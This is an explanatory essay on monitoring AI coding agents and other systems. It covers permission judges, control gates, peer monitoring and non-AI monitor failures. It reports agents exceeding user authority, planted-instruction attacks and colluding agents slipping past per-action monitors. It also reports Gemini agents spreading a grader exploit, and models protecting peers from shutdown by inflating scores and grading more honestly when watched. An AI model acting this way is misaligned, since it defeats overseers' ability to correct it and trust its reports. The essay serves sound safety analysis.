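| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 68% |

With the first stage alone, the second row would have 93 correct blocks and about 85,000 false alarms, so it's understandable that Anthropic accepted more misses to get rid of the false alarms.

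This arithmetic is also why refusals go to the agent first. If each one went to a person, that person would get 48 needless interruptions for every justified one. An agent that receives a mistaken refusal usually loses only one attempt.

The number of blocks is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto include a refusal, and presents this as a sign that auto mode is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and 26 reviewed actions per session, about 10% of sessions would include a refusal even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

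### People and the judge on the same commands

In August, Anthropic published a direct comparison between the judge and people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt replaced the real command with a clearly dangerous one, which had no effect if approved.

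The testers refused 13.6% of these commands and the judge blocked 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Judge blocked | Judge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't be the main reason they missed so many, though, because they approved about five out of six even early on.

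The experiment is strong evidence that a stream of permission prompts is a weak safeguard when people have little reason to read them. The testers and the judge assessed the same commands, the testers couldn't prepare for the measurement, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The study is much weaker evidence about how developers guard their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own, such as a database, to lose by approving a command. The commands were also clearly dangerous, with no suggestion that anyone had authorised them, so the study did not test the questions of consent behind most of the judge's misses in March. It also did not count false alarms, so a judge that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

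The breakdown also suggests that adding a check by a tired human would help very little. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the judge blocked but only 5% of those it missed, evidently because some commands were hard for both. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for the judge alone.

Data from real sessions agree with the experiment's results but are more uncertain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages don't measure how common such harm is among all sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

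### A stress test on ambiguous requests

An independent test produced far worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how vague, broad and risky they were. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change and which similar items it had to leave alone, such as another job with the same ticket number.

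The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the user's authority. Auto mode let through 115 of these, or 81%.

Some never reached the judge. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a review, and 51 of those exceeded the request. Among the 160 actions that the judge did review, it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones, or 70%, and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones, or 32%. It therefore blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than choosing at random. (The agent sometimes retried blocked commands one item at a time, which inflates the second figure.)

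Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, where an agent that oversteps often does so conspicuously. The stress test put permitted and forbidden items side by side, so the right verdict depended on exactly what the user's words covered and who owned each item. The judge was worst equipped for these cases because it was already weak at judging consent, and the facts about ownership were often in tool results that it doesn't receive.

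The judge also seemed to rely on rough signs of danger. It missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request was broad, though differences between the chores explain part of that gap. When the request concerned live systems, misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

A miss rate depends on both the judge and the cases it reviews. Auto mode missed 6% of synthetic leaks, 8% of the harmful sessions in Sistla and colleagues' tests, 11% of the commands in the user study, 17% of real overeager actions and 70% of the ambiguous ones it reviewed here. A company that wants to know its own rate has to collect cases from its own work.

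The stress test was limited to simulated tools, one agent model, one run per request and the version of auto mode available in April. It also counted every unauthorised action equally, whether the agent restarted a harmless service or deleted somebody's data.

### Harm that the command's text doesn't show

The judge can also lack information because a command's text doesn't always show what the command will do. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and rebuild a project, and the agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. In one project, this deletes only temporary files. In another, the request and command are identical, but a script that the command calls also deletes the source code.

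Researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for also destroys a file it shouldn't touch. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They gave one judge different kinds of information and compared that judge with existing monitors.

| Monitor | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 63% | 4% |
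| Judge with the full conversation | 18% | 62% |
| The same, plus the judge's prediction of the command's effects | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with observed effects instead of predicted ones | 8% | 1% |

The system first runs the command in isolation to observe its effects, as Tether does. But it then gives the judge a short report of changed files, attempted connections and passwords read, instead of applying fixed rules. If the judge refuses the command, the agent receives the reason.

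Without the report, the judge could avoid harm only by treating every command as suspect. Observing a command's effects helped it recognise the harmless twins, but predicting those effects did not. Observation added only about half a second to each approved command.

These tasks favour the method because every harm was a changed file, which the report would list. On a separate set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, 20% ended in harm with no monitor, 15% with auto mode and 7% with the new system. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its judge and another company's model as the agent, so its results with Anthropic's own models could differ. The report also covers only what a tool does in a single run, so harm that a command sets up for later may not appear in it.

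### OpenAI's judge at the edge of a sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a judge more sparingly. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. Under OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent rules only on requests to go beyond those limits.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the judge, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, and the dangerous ones needed to leave the sandbox, about one of the seven refusals would be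 justified. That is much better than one in 49, partly because the judge reviewed only 7% of actions and so had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

OpenAI's judge, Auto-review, instead receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, so it could check who owns a branch. However, it reads more text that might mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to trick it into approving commands.

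Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also refused about 90% of actions that resulted from planted instructions, and 99.3% of those in the most serious categories. It approved 99.1% of real requests. OpenAI's overeager cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, so we can't use Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate and auto mode's 17% to rank the two judges.

One evaluation tested both products on the same scenarios. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to plant misleading instructions where agents would read them. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against a GPT model with auto-review. Without a judge, the success rates were 0.09% and 19%, respectively. The Claude models rarely followed the planted instructions even without a judge, so their judge had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while auto-review stopped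 about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. The test therefore provides more information about the agents than about which judge is better.

OpenAI's judge never reviews what happens inside the sandbox. This is a weakness because an agent can delete the user's source code without leaving the sandbox. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their tests would not have reached the judge.

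### Fixed checks at the point of action

If the missing facts are in a database, a monitor can use them without a language model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this with a simulated customer-service agent for an airline. The agent had instructions to follow the airline's policies, but its tools carried out any correctly formatted request, even if the policies forbade it. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

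Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates. Each gate reads the database just before the agent changes a record and blocks the change if it would break a particular rule. The cancellation gate, for example, checks the fare type, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. The agent receives the reason for a blocked change and can try something else.

GPT-4o mini, a small model, completed 42% of 250 trials correctly with the gates, up from 30% without them. A repeat with 750 trials gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61% to 72%, though only in a single small experiment. These gates raised success because a forbidden change would have spoiled the task anyway, whereas Ray's gate made an agent less successful at its real tasks by blocking so much acceptable work.

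The gates were especially useful when a customer lied. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 trials with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation gate used facts from the database, so the customer's false claims had no effect on it.

A fixed check can also be consistently wrong. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, but only two of the 42 refusals by a gate for baggage rules were. In a retail test where the tools already enforced the shop's rules, gates added nothing, and a coding error in one of them blocked some legitimate requests. Even a correct refusal doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. In one airline task, the agent ran into the same refusal repeatedly and failed all five trials.

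Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the airline's policies but tested them on a single set of tasks, so the gates could do worse on new tasks. Some of the gain may also come from the explanations attached to the refusals, which gave the agent information about the rules.

### Rules, judges and both together

In *CARE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed rules, model judges and a combination of the two on the same 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous. CARE is a set of rules that break a command into its parts and score it on what it does, which files it touches and whether it matches known attack patterns. In the combined version, a model judge decides the cases that the score doesn't clearly mark as safe or dangerous.

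| Monitor | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 simple text patterns | 17% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Model judge (a general coding model) | 67% | 11% | 46 ms |
| Model judge (IBM's Granite Guardian) | 82% | 46% | 17 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 76% | 1.8% | 0.3 ms |
| CARE, rules and judge | 76% | 0.9% | 2.3 ms |

The careful rules performed much better than the simple patterns. They also caught more harmful commands than the general model while blocking far fewer harmless ones. Adding the judge to the rules helped little. It received 23 of the 549 commands and corrected three false alarms, an improvement that could be due to chance.

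This comparison probably makes the rules look better than they are. The model judges were small by current standards, and the researchers had tuned the rules on other commands from the same collections. On two unfamiliar collections of dangerous commands, the general model outscored the combined version of CARE by 84 to 69 and 74 to 66, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms.

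Rules also fail when the command's text is uninformative. When Wu and colleagues tried CARE on their tasks with hidden harm, 70% still ended in harm, compared with 72% with no monitor. On these tasks, giving the monitor a better view of the command's effects improved results much more than changing how it judged the text.

Auto mode combines the user's permission rules with a language model judge. The rules apply first, so the judge can't block an action that an overly broad rule allows. Anthropic found that nearly half of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and that most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode therefore suspends the broad rules.

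The judge can't override a fixed rule that denies an action. A user who doesn't want the agent to upload code to the server can write such a rule or tell the agent "don't push". The judge also enforces instructions given in conversation, including some that no fixed rule could express, such as "wait until I review before deploying". But it finds these instructions by rereading the conversation at every check. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prohibition can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, because the message that stated it may be removed.

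## Agents that monitor one another

In Claude Code, review goes only one way, from the judge to the coding agent. This makes sense when the builder has reason to trust one part more than the other. In a fleet of identical delivery robots, or a team of software agents that all run the same model, no member is the obvious choice for judge. The builder can instead use *peer monitoring*, in which agents of equal standing judge one another.

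When agents monitor one another, a fault report may come from the faulty agent. If robot A reports that robot B's brakes have failed, either B has bad brakes or A has a bad sensor. If B also reports a fault in A, an engineer who has only these two reports can't tell which robot to take off the street.

### Finding the culprit from the reports

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, studied computers built from units that can test one another, and worked out when the units' reports are enough to identify the faulty ones. In their model, a working unit always reports correctly on the unit it tests. A faulty unit's report may be right or wrong, so it can't be relied on. Someone outside the system reads all the reports, knowing only that at most *t* units are faulty.

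Take three units in a ring, where A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and at most one is faulty. There are eight possible sets of reports.

| A's report on B | B's report on C | C's report on A | Faulty unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Fine | Fine | None |
| Fine | Fine | Faulty | A |
| Faulty | Fine | Faulty | A |
| Faulty | Fine | Fine | B |
| Faulty | Faulty | Fine | B |
| Fine | Faulty | Fine | C |
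| Fine | Faulty | Faulty | C |
| Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Impossible with one fault |

In the third row, A accuses B, and C accuses A. B can't be the only faulty unit, because then C would be a working unit that had made a false accusation, which the model rules out. C can't be either, because then A's accusation would be false in the same way. The faulty unit is therefore A. The same reasoning works for every row, so the accuser to believe is the one whose own tester has cleared it.

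For larger systems, Preparata and colleagues proved that two conditions are necessary for identifying up to *t* faulty units at once.

- The system needs at least 2*t* + 1 units. With only 2*t*, half of them could be faulty. Each half could then clear its own members and accuse the other half, and the reports would be the same whichever half was faulty.
- At least *t* other units must test each unit. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty, and the limit of *t* would still leave room for the tested unit to be faulty too. No reliable report would show whether it was.

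These conditions are not always sufficient, but Hakimi and Amin (1974) showed in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that they are if no two units test each other. Suppose instead that A and B test each other and A also tests C. There are still three units, each with a tester, but if A and B accuse each other and A clears C, the faulty unit could be either A or B.

Identifying six faults at once requires at least 13 units and 78 tests. If an engineer can replace one faulty unit and then test again, a design by Preparata and colleagues needs only 23 tests per round. A ring of five units, A to E, shows why replacing one at a time is easier. Suppose D reports E as faulty, E reports A as faulty, and the other reports are clean. If up to two units may be faulty, either E alone is faulty or both E and A are. E is faulty either way, so the engineer can replace it and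 find out about A in the next round.

The model allows for collusion, because faulty units may report whatever they have agreed on, but it works only if no more than *t* units are faulty. If B and C are both faulty in the ring of three, B can report that C is working while C reports that A is faulty. A's correct report that B is faulty then appears false, and the table identifies A, the only working unit, as the faulty one.

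The assumption that a working tester is always right is reasonable for a circuit but not for a language model. If all three units are working and A mistakenly reports that B is faulty, the table lists B as the faulty unit.

### Agreeing without a referee

The ring also needs someone trustworthy to read the reports. If the robots have to decide among themselves, a faulty one can send different reports to different peers. Getting all the working agents to reach the same decision despite this is called *Byzantine agreement*. With unsigned messages, tolerating *t* faulty agents requires at least 3*t* + 1 agents in total. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) starts from this condition, which dates from the early 1980s.

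Three robots are too few to cope if one of them is faulty. Suppose A tells B to stop, but C tells B that A's order was to keep going. Either A gave them different orders or C is misreporting what A said, and B can't tell which. With a fourth robot, D, each of the three that receive A's order can compare it with what the other two report receiving and follow the majority. If A is faulty, B, C and D all end up with the same three accounts and make the same decision.

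In the 1967 model, a working tester finds out directly whether another unit is faulty, and everyone relies on the same set of reports. In Byzantine agreement, the agents can only compare messages, so tolerating six faults takes 19 agents instead of 13.

Language-model agents can fail to agree even when there are enough of them to make agreement possible. Anand and Pappas had 15 agents, using a small Llama model, try to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. Other agents tried to prevent agreement by proposing very high or very low numbers. In theory, a suitable procedure could reach agreement despite up to seven of these saboteurs. At one standard setting, the honest agents agreed in seven of ten trials with no saboteurs, one of ten with two and three of ten with four.

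Anand and Pappas then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent read them. With two or four saboteurs, the honest agents now agreed in all ten trials. This was easy because the saboteurs pushed towards the extremes, and a saboteur whose proposals stayed within the honest agents' range could get past the filter. The task also had no correct number, so the trials tested only whether the agents agreed, and monitors that agree on a verdict can still be wrong.

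*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested two Qwen models on a similar task and found that a single saboteur made agreement collapse. Even with no saboteurs, the agents agreed less often when they were told there might be some.

### Overhearing a neighbour

Peer monitoring had an early test in wireless networks without base stations, where devices pass along one another's messages. Some devices agree to forward a message and then drop it, because they are overloaded, broken, malicious or saving their batteries. *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (Marti, Giuli and colleagues, 2000) proposed two tools to deal with this, a *watchdog* and a *pathrater*.

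Suppose device A passes a message to B, which should pass it to C. A is too far away to reach C directly, but can overhear B's radio. A's watchdog keeps a copy of the message and listens for B to send it on. If it hears a match, it deletes the copy. If it hears nothing within a set time, it counts a failure against B, and after too many failures it reports B to the original sender.

The pathrater uses these reports to choose a route. Each device gives the others a rating, normally between 0 and 0.8, and chooses the path with the highest average. A device that a watchdog has reported gets a rating of −100, so any path through it has a negative average.

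Marti and colleagues simulated 50 moving devices, up to 40% of which dropped every data message they were supposed to forward. With 40% misbehaving and moderate movement, the tools increased the number of messages delivered by 17% and raised routing traffic from 9% to 17% of data traffic. When the devices moved constantly, the gain was 27% and routing traffic rose from 12% to 24%. On average, more than 80% of messages still arrived. Most of the added traffic came from searching for new routes, and the watchdogs added very little.

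The watchdogs also raised many false alarms, about 111 per 200-second run when every device was behaving properly but moving constantly. These had almost no effect on how many messages arrived. Marti and colleagues suggest that many of the wrongly flagged devices were moving out of range or were in crowded areas, so avoiding them was sensible anyway. A false alarm also did little harm, since messages took another route. The same error rate would be unacceptable if each alarm switched off a delivery robot.

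The penalty may even benefit a selfish device. Once other devices avoid it, it no longer has to use battery power relaying their messages, and nothing in the scheme stops it from sending its own.

Marti and colleagues list six weaknesses. Another transmission can keep A from hearing B's. A can hear B send a message without knowing whether C received it. B can adjust its signal to reach A but not C, or drop few enough messages to avoid triggering a report. The other two weaknesses are false accusation and collusion.

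If device A falsely claims that its neighbour B is dropping messages, the sender may still receive acknowledgements from the destination, which shows that B did not drop everything. If A hides the acknowledgements, B will notice and report A to the destination. The simulations didn't test this defence, because the misbehaving devices only dropped messages and never lied about their neighbours.

Marti and colleagues have no such answer to collusion. If C drops messages and B doesn't report it, A can't find out, because it only hears B forwarding them correctly. Diagnosing *t* faults requires *t* others to test each unit, and each device on the path has just one watcher, so the reports can't be relied on if there is more than one fault. Marti and colleagues suggest never placing two untrusted devices next to each other on a path, which requires some trusted devices.

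*Observation-based Cooperation Enforcement in Ad hoc Networks* describes a later scheme, OCEAN, in which each device relies only on what it observes of its own neighbours. This prevents false reports from turning distant devices against an innocent one, but each device has to discover its bad neighbours for itself.

### Comparing teammates' plans

Teammates on a joint mission can check whether they are all still carrying out the same plan, whereas a watchdog checks one narrow action. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, developed this kind of team monitoring for simulated helicopter pilots.

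In one mission, a scout and two attackers were flying to a waypoint. The attackers were supposed to land there while the scout flew ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the waypoint, so that attacker flew on with the scout. None of the pilots noticed, because they had received no message indicating a problem. People watching such failures on a screen usually spotted them quickly.

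Kaminka and Tambe's monitor works out which plans could explain each teammate's movements, then checks whether the team could all be following the same one. An attacker that has landed could be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order to halt, but it can't still be following the flight plan. The attacker that is still flying can therefore detect a disagreement without knowing which plan its teammate is following. If it correctly guesses that the teammate is waiting at the waypoint, it can infer that the teammate has detected the waypoint, and correct its own failure to do so.

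The scout is harder to interpret because it flies forward under both plans. A monitor can assume that its teammates agree whenever their movements allow it, which avoids false alarms but misses some disagreements. Or it can assume that they disagree whenever possible, which catches every disagreement but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe proved that a single monitor will be prone to at least one of these errors if it uses a fixed rule to choose an interpretation based only on how far the plans agree.

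They tried all eight combinations of pilots detecting or missing the waypoint. In six of these, the pilots really were following different plans.

| Monitor | Assumption in unclear cases | Disagreements detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Teammates agree | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Attacker | Teammates disagree | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Scout | Teammates agree | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

The scout did better because the attackers fly under one plan and land under the other, so their movements show which plan they are following. If all the pilots monitor one another and assume agreement in unclear cases, the team catches every disagreement and raises no false alarms, provided that for any two plans, at least one pilot would behave visibly differently under each. Peer monitoring can therefore do better than a single monitor simply because the peers have different views of the situation.

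The guarantee also requires each monitor to include the true plan among its possible explanations. It covers only disagreements, so if all three pilots miss the waypoint and fly on together, nobody raises an alarm. In Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary count, somewhat more than 30% of the reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationship between agents, and the rest would need a different kind of monitor.

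### Monitors that monitor one another

If a monitor can fail, the builder may want a second monitor to check it, a third to check the second, and so on without end. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) avoids this by having two or more monitors watch one another as well as the main system, so that none goes unchecked. Much of the same code can do both jobs, which limits the added complexity. The monitors run at the same time because, if they took turns, one that failed could prevent the next from running.

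Kennedy had tested the basic idea on a simulated vehicle that collected treasure, avoided ditches and recharged its battery. Its program was made of rules, and each monitor learned which rules normally ran during each activity. If the pattern looked wrong and the vehicle's situation was unexpectedly getting worse, the monitor replaced the affected rules with a trusted backup.

The monitors also had to learn how a working monitor behaves. They first learned how the vehicle normally operates, in a protected environment. Then they took turns, one repairing damage to the vehicle's program while the other observed. After that, each could recognise when the other was failing to do its job.

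Two monitors can still report each other as faulty, and by the 2*t* + 1 condition nobody can tell from their reports alone which one is. Kennedy also ran three monitors that voted, which worked in a restricted simulated world. Another proposal is to let the first monitor to reach a decision block the others until its repair has had time to work. This stops the monitors from undoing one another's repairs, but a corrupted monitor might be the first to act.

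The loop therefore replaces trust in a top monitor with trust that most of the monitors are working, that the backups are clean and that nothing interfered with the training. It also conflicts with isolation, because the monitors must be able to alter one another to make repairs, so a corrupted monitor could wrongly alter a healthy one. A builder could reduce this danger by requiring a vote before any repair, though this would delay repairs somewhat. Kennedy notes that voting also makes the training harder, because the monitors must learn to recognise normal voting as well.

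Kennedy points out that one monitor can challenge another's description of the main system only if the two use different models or methods. For example, one could track which rules run while the other tracks how the contents of memory change. If both use the same knowledge in the same way, the second has no basis for contradicting the first.

### Gateways that share a sensible rule

The 2018 NATO workshop report by Kott and colleagues gives an example of what can happen without this variety. Autonomous network gateways each learn to slow down when traffic from a single source suddenly increases. This can be sensible for one gateway, since the surge could be an attack. But an emergency can also cause a surge, and if every gateway follows the same rule, they will all slow the network when people need it most.

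Peer monitoring wouldn't help if each gateway judged its neighbours by that rule, because each would find the others doing what it would do itself. Testing the gateways one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either. Blowers, Harney and Wehner, who give this example, therefore call for varied logic and for tests of whole groups. They argue that people avoid some failures of this kind because they don't all reason the same way.

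The example is a thought experiment and includes no design for the varied logic. Having separate teams write the rules may not provide enough variety, as Knight and Leveson showed. Variety also makes disagreements harder to interpret. The helicopter pilots could treat a difference in plans as a sure sign of failure because they were all supposed to be following the same plan. Two gateways with different rules may disagree even when both are working properly.

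### Tests with language-model agents

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) describes a set of tools for testing teams of language-model agents with different safeguards. In one group of tests, several agents fixed separate problems in the same software project while a smaller model monitored them, judging each action in isolation. The monitor wasn't a peer of the agents, but the results also matter for peers that review one another's actions one at a time.

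| Safeguard | Harm succeeds with one bad agent | Harm succeeds with two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Monitor that judges each action by itself | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that also remembers earlier actions | 12% | 34% |

The monitor was very effective against a single bad agent but had no measurable effect on a colluding pair. Hagag and colleagues explain that each agent's actions can look harmless on their own. The guardian did no better, so remembering earlier actions was not enough. The samples were small, and the true rate for the colluding pair with the monitor could be anywhere from 19% to 44%, so the monitor may have had a modest effect that the test couldn't detect.

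The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, and they completed about as many tasks as before. Raising the alarm threshold removed the false alarms, but the single bad agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

Hagag and colleagues used attacks that didn't adapt to the safeguards, so the safeguards may do worse in practice. Collusion is not always worth preventing. In a separate test where agents divided up software tasks, the colluding agents gained no measurable advantage even without a safeguard.

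*The Troy Moment* (2026) cites other work that also implies that monitors of individual agents become weaker when a harmful task is split between several agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, one of ORBIT's creators, similarly concludes from three real incidents that a group may be unsafe even if each agent seems safe by itself. A monitor for a team therefore has to examine the combined result, such as the whole set of code changes before release.

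Agents can also score one another's answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design in which some agents produce answers and others evaluate them all. The system combines the evaluators' scores using a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. When each score is a single number, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 7, 7 and 8 and two faulty ones give it 0, the median is 7, while the average is 4.4.

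This method withstands faulty evaluators as long as most evaluators are honest. It gives no protection when the honest majority share a blind spot, which is quite likely because language models make correlated errors.

Some earlier designs let each agent state how confident it was in its own answer and favoured the most confident agents, so a faulty agent can gain influence by claiming to be certain. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), the agent that receives an answer works out how much confidence to place in it, so the sender can't set its own rating.

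### Whistleblowers and lenient judges

Agents sometimes start to monitor one another without being asked. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a run in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. According to the researchers' account, quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), the agents correctly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. The cheat then spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 as solved.

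About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing others' work, boycotting or filing complaints. This is encouraging, since more agents objected than cheated. But the cheats still got through the rest of the problem set. Complaints can stop a cheat only if somebody acts on them quickly. A builder could have the grader suspend new results when several agents report a flaw, though a few faulty agents could then hold up everyone's work. The run was a single case study, so it can't show how often agents would object in other settings.

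In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, however, all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that this included inflating the scores of peers they were supposed to grade. Some models appeared to grade more honestly when they thought people were watching, so ordinary tests could underestimate the problem.

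Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a piece of code barely changed how it rated the code, but in their tests the rating didn't decide whether another model would be shut down. A builder could try not telling the judge which agent it is grading or what happens if the score is low. It isn't known whether this would remove the leniency, and a capable judge might guess the missing facts.

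Adding more judges would help if only a few were lenient, because the others could outvote them. But if every judge runs a model with the same tendency to be lenient, all of them may be faulty, in which case adding more can't satisfy the 2*t* + 1 condition.

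## How monitors fail and how they are kept working

A lenient peer can have all the information it needs and still give the wrong verdict. Other monitors fail because they never receive evidence of a fault, they intervene when nothing is wrong, or somebody has switched them off.

### Errors that look like normal work

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a monitor for software agents that look things up with tools such as a weather service or a calendar. The monitor stopped the agent from answering if two tool calls had failed, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. These checks took about 7 millionths of a second per task, while the agent's model took 3.6 seconds.

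With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the monitor did only slightly better than withholding answers at random. It withheld a third of all answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 56% to 33%. Withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37%.

Even that small advantage came from a crude marking scheme, which accepted an answer if it shared a few words with a description of the task. Gurram then re-marked the answers by recalculating what the tools should have returned. The monitor had stopped 186 of the tasks that could be marked this way. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, whereas a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The agent's answers varied between runs, which makes the comparison less precise, but there is no sign that the monitor was picking out wrong answers.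 Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that it reduced hallucinations in every agent that called tools.

The monitor also missed calls that were well formed but wrong. Gurram changed one detail of the agent's first call to another valid value, such as asking for the weather in Manchester when the user wanted London. This raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52% to 75%. The rule about failed calls stopped 3.2% of 374 tasks with an altered call, and 3.5% of the same tasks without one. The weather service answers a question about Manchester normally, so there was no failure to count. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to compare the city in the call with the city in the user's request, as Gurram suggests.

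### A timer that stopped a healthy helicopter

In April 2021, while NASA was preparing its Ingenuity helicopter for the first powered flight on another planet, a high-speed test of the rotors on Mars ended early. A watchdog timer had run out while the flight computer was changing from its pre-flight mode to its flight mode. NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021) reports that the helicopter was healthy and the timer had "worked as planned". A watchdog timer can run out on a healthy system because it measures only time, so it can't distinguish a slightly slow change of mode from a frozen computer.

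The engineers could replace the flight software, which had been stable for nearly two years, or send a few extra commands to shift the timing slightly. The commands would work in only about 85% of attempts, but the team chose them because they left the helicopter's configuration unchanged and a failed attempt would leave it safely on the ground, ready to try again. The project manager, MiMi Aung, explains this choice in NASA's *Why We Choose to Try Our First Helicopter Flight on Monday* (2021).

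Each attempt had a 15% chance of a timeout, so the chance of at least one timeout in four attempts was 48%. On 29 April the helicopter failed to enter flight mode for its fourth flight, and NASA (2021) described the failure as in line with expectations. NASA could accept this rate of false alarms because a grounded helicopter is safe. A monitor that intervenes in flight must have a much lower rate.

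### Protection against a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

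The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains that the computers were responding to false data. The computers were programmed to prevent stalls, which happen when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. This angle is normally 2 or 3 degrees in cruise. Three separate units reported it to the computers, and one had begun to send occasional false values of about 50 degrees, marked as valid. The other two worked normally throughout.

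The designers had planned for one bad unit, and the computers handled its data as follows:

1. They compared the three values 25 times a second. If one stayed far from the middle value for more than a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. If the value from unit 1 or unit 2 jumped, they used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they took the average of units 1 and 2 once without checking it against unit 3.

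A single short spike did no harm, but the computers accepted a second spike if it was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees is about 26, so two protections responded at once, and their commands added up to a 10-degree nose-down movement of the elevators on the tail. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Each computer had a second channel that repeated the calculations, with software written by a different team. ATSB notes that both teams worked from the same specification, so the second channel followed the same flawed procedure and did not flag it. The second channel did detect a small discrepancy, because the two channels read the data at slightly different moments, and another computer took over. That computer also followed the procedure and pushed the nose down again less than three minutes after the first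 dive. A safety bag has its own specification to reduce the risk of a shared flaw like this.

However, the designers had limited the harm a false alarm could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high values, and by then the computers would have rejected the faulty unit. The other protection worked only at high speed with the wheels and flaps up. The Bureau thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused a worse accident than this one.

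It was the only accident of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, which met the certification limit for an event this severe. No realistic amount of test flying would have exposed the flaw, so someone had to anticipate frequent spikes, which the reviews, simulations and safety assessment of the early 1990s had not fully considered. Airbus has since redesigned the procedure.

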